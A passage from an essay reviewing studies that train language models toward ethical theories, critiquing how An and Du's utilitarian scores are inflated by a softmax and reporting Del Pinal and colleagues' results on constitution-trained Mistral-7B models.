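An and Du measure how often the model's choices agree with each theory and then apply a softmax function, which turns the three rates into shares that add up to 1 and can greatly exaggerate the differences between them. A score of 0.964 therefore doesn't mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer in 96.4% of cases. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, for example, agreement rates of 80%, 38% and 42% would give 0.964, 0.014 and 0.022, the reported scores for the utilitarian model. An and Du also report the best score reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which inflates the results, but this matters little for the utilitarian model because its best score came at the final step.

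The model clearly learned something that applies to new dilemmas, which goes further than what Gemma learned from one game. But it may have learned a shortcut here too. Claude's utilitarian choice in the soldier scenario breaks a familiar moral rule, and An and Du trained only on cases where the theories disagree. If the utilitarian option usually breaks such a rule in those cases, a model could do well by choosing whatever a conventional person would refuse to do. Testing this would require dilemmas in which breaking the rule makes the outcome worse.

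The reward contains no sum of payoffs, so nobody has to observe how much each person gains or loses. Claude's judgement replaces that measurement, and utilitarians could dispute it. For example, killing a wounded prisoner might make enemy soldiers less willing to surrender, so a utilitarian who considers the longer-term consequences could favour refusing.

#### A consequentialist constitution

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) studied models trained on four "constitutions", each a list of ten principles. Three drew on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics respectively, and the fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans. Under the consequentialist constitution, the model was to judge actions by their outcomes, but it could use total welfare, average welfare, extra weight for the worse-off or several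 other measures. The constitution therefore left open most of the choices about distribution that the sum reward settles.

They began with Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, and first trained it to be helpful without any concern for safety. A larger model then criticised and rewrote its answers to harmful requests according to one of the constitutions. They trained each version of Mistral on 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

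Before this training, more than 90% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, and all four constitutions reduced that share substantially. The virtue-ethics version was the safest overall, the consequentialist and deontological versions did not differ significantly from each other, and the subordinate version was the least safe.

Del Pinal and colleagues also trained versions on a single kind of harmful request, to see how far the effect would spread. Among those trained only on requests for help with harassment, the consequentialist version was the safest on the general test. They trained other versions only on requests for help with illegal acts, excluding any that also involved misinformation. When tested on misinformation, the consequentialist version in this group did worse than the deontological and virtue-ethics ones, even though its aim looks the most general.

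The models also answered 360 questions about whether they would make a given statement, such as one in favor of following strict moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. Training on the consequentialist constitution made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones. The narrowly trained versions shifted the same way, but less, even though their safety examples covered only one kind of harmful request.

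The results may differ from Gemma's because the rewritten answers could connect the training to ideas from pretraining, which includes a great deal of writing about consequences, harm and happiness. Gemma's training used only "action1", a table and a reward, and didn't indicate that the reward was a total. But the questionnaire tests a model's statements about ethics, and some of the shift could come from repeating the vocabulary of the rewritten answers. Del Pinal and colleagues didn't give their models payoff tables, so we don't know whether the consequentialist version would defect in a game like Defective Coordination.
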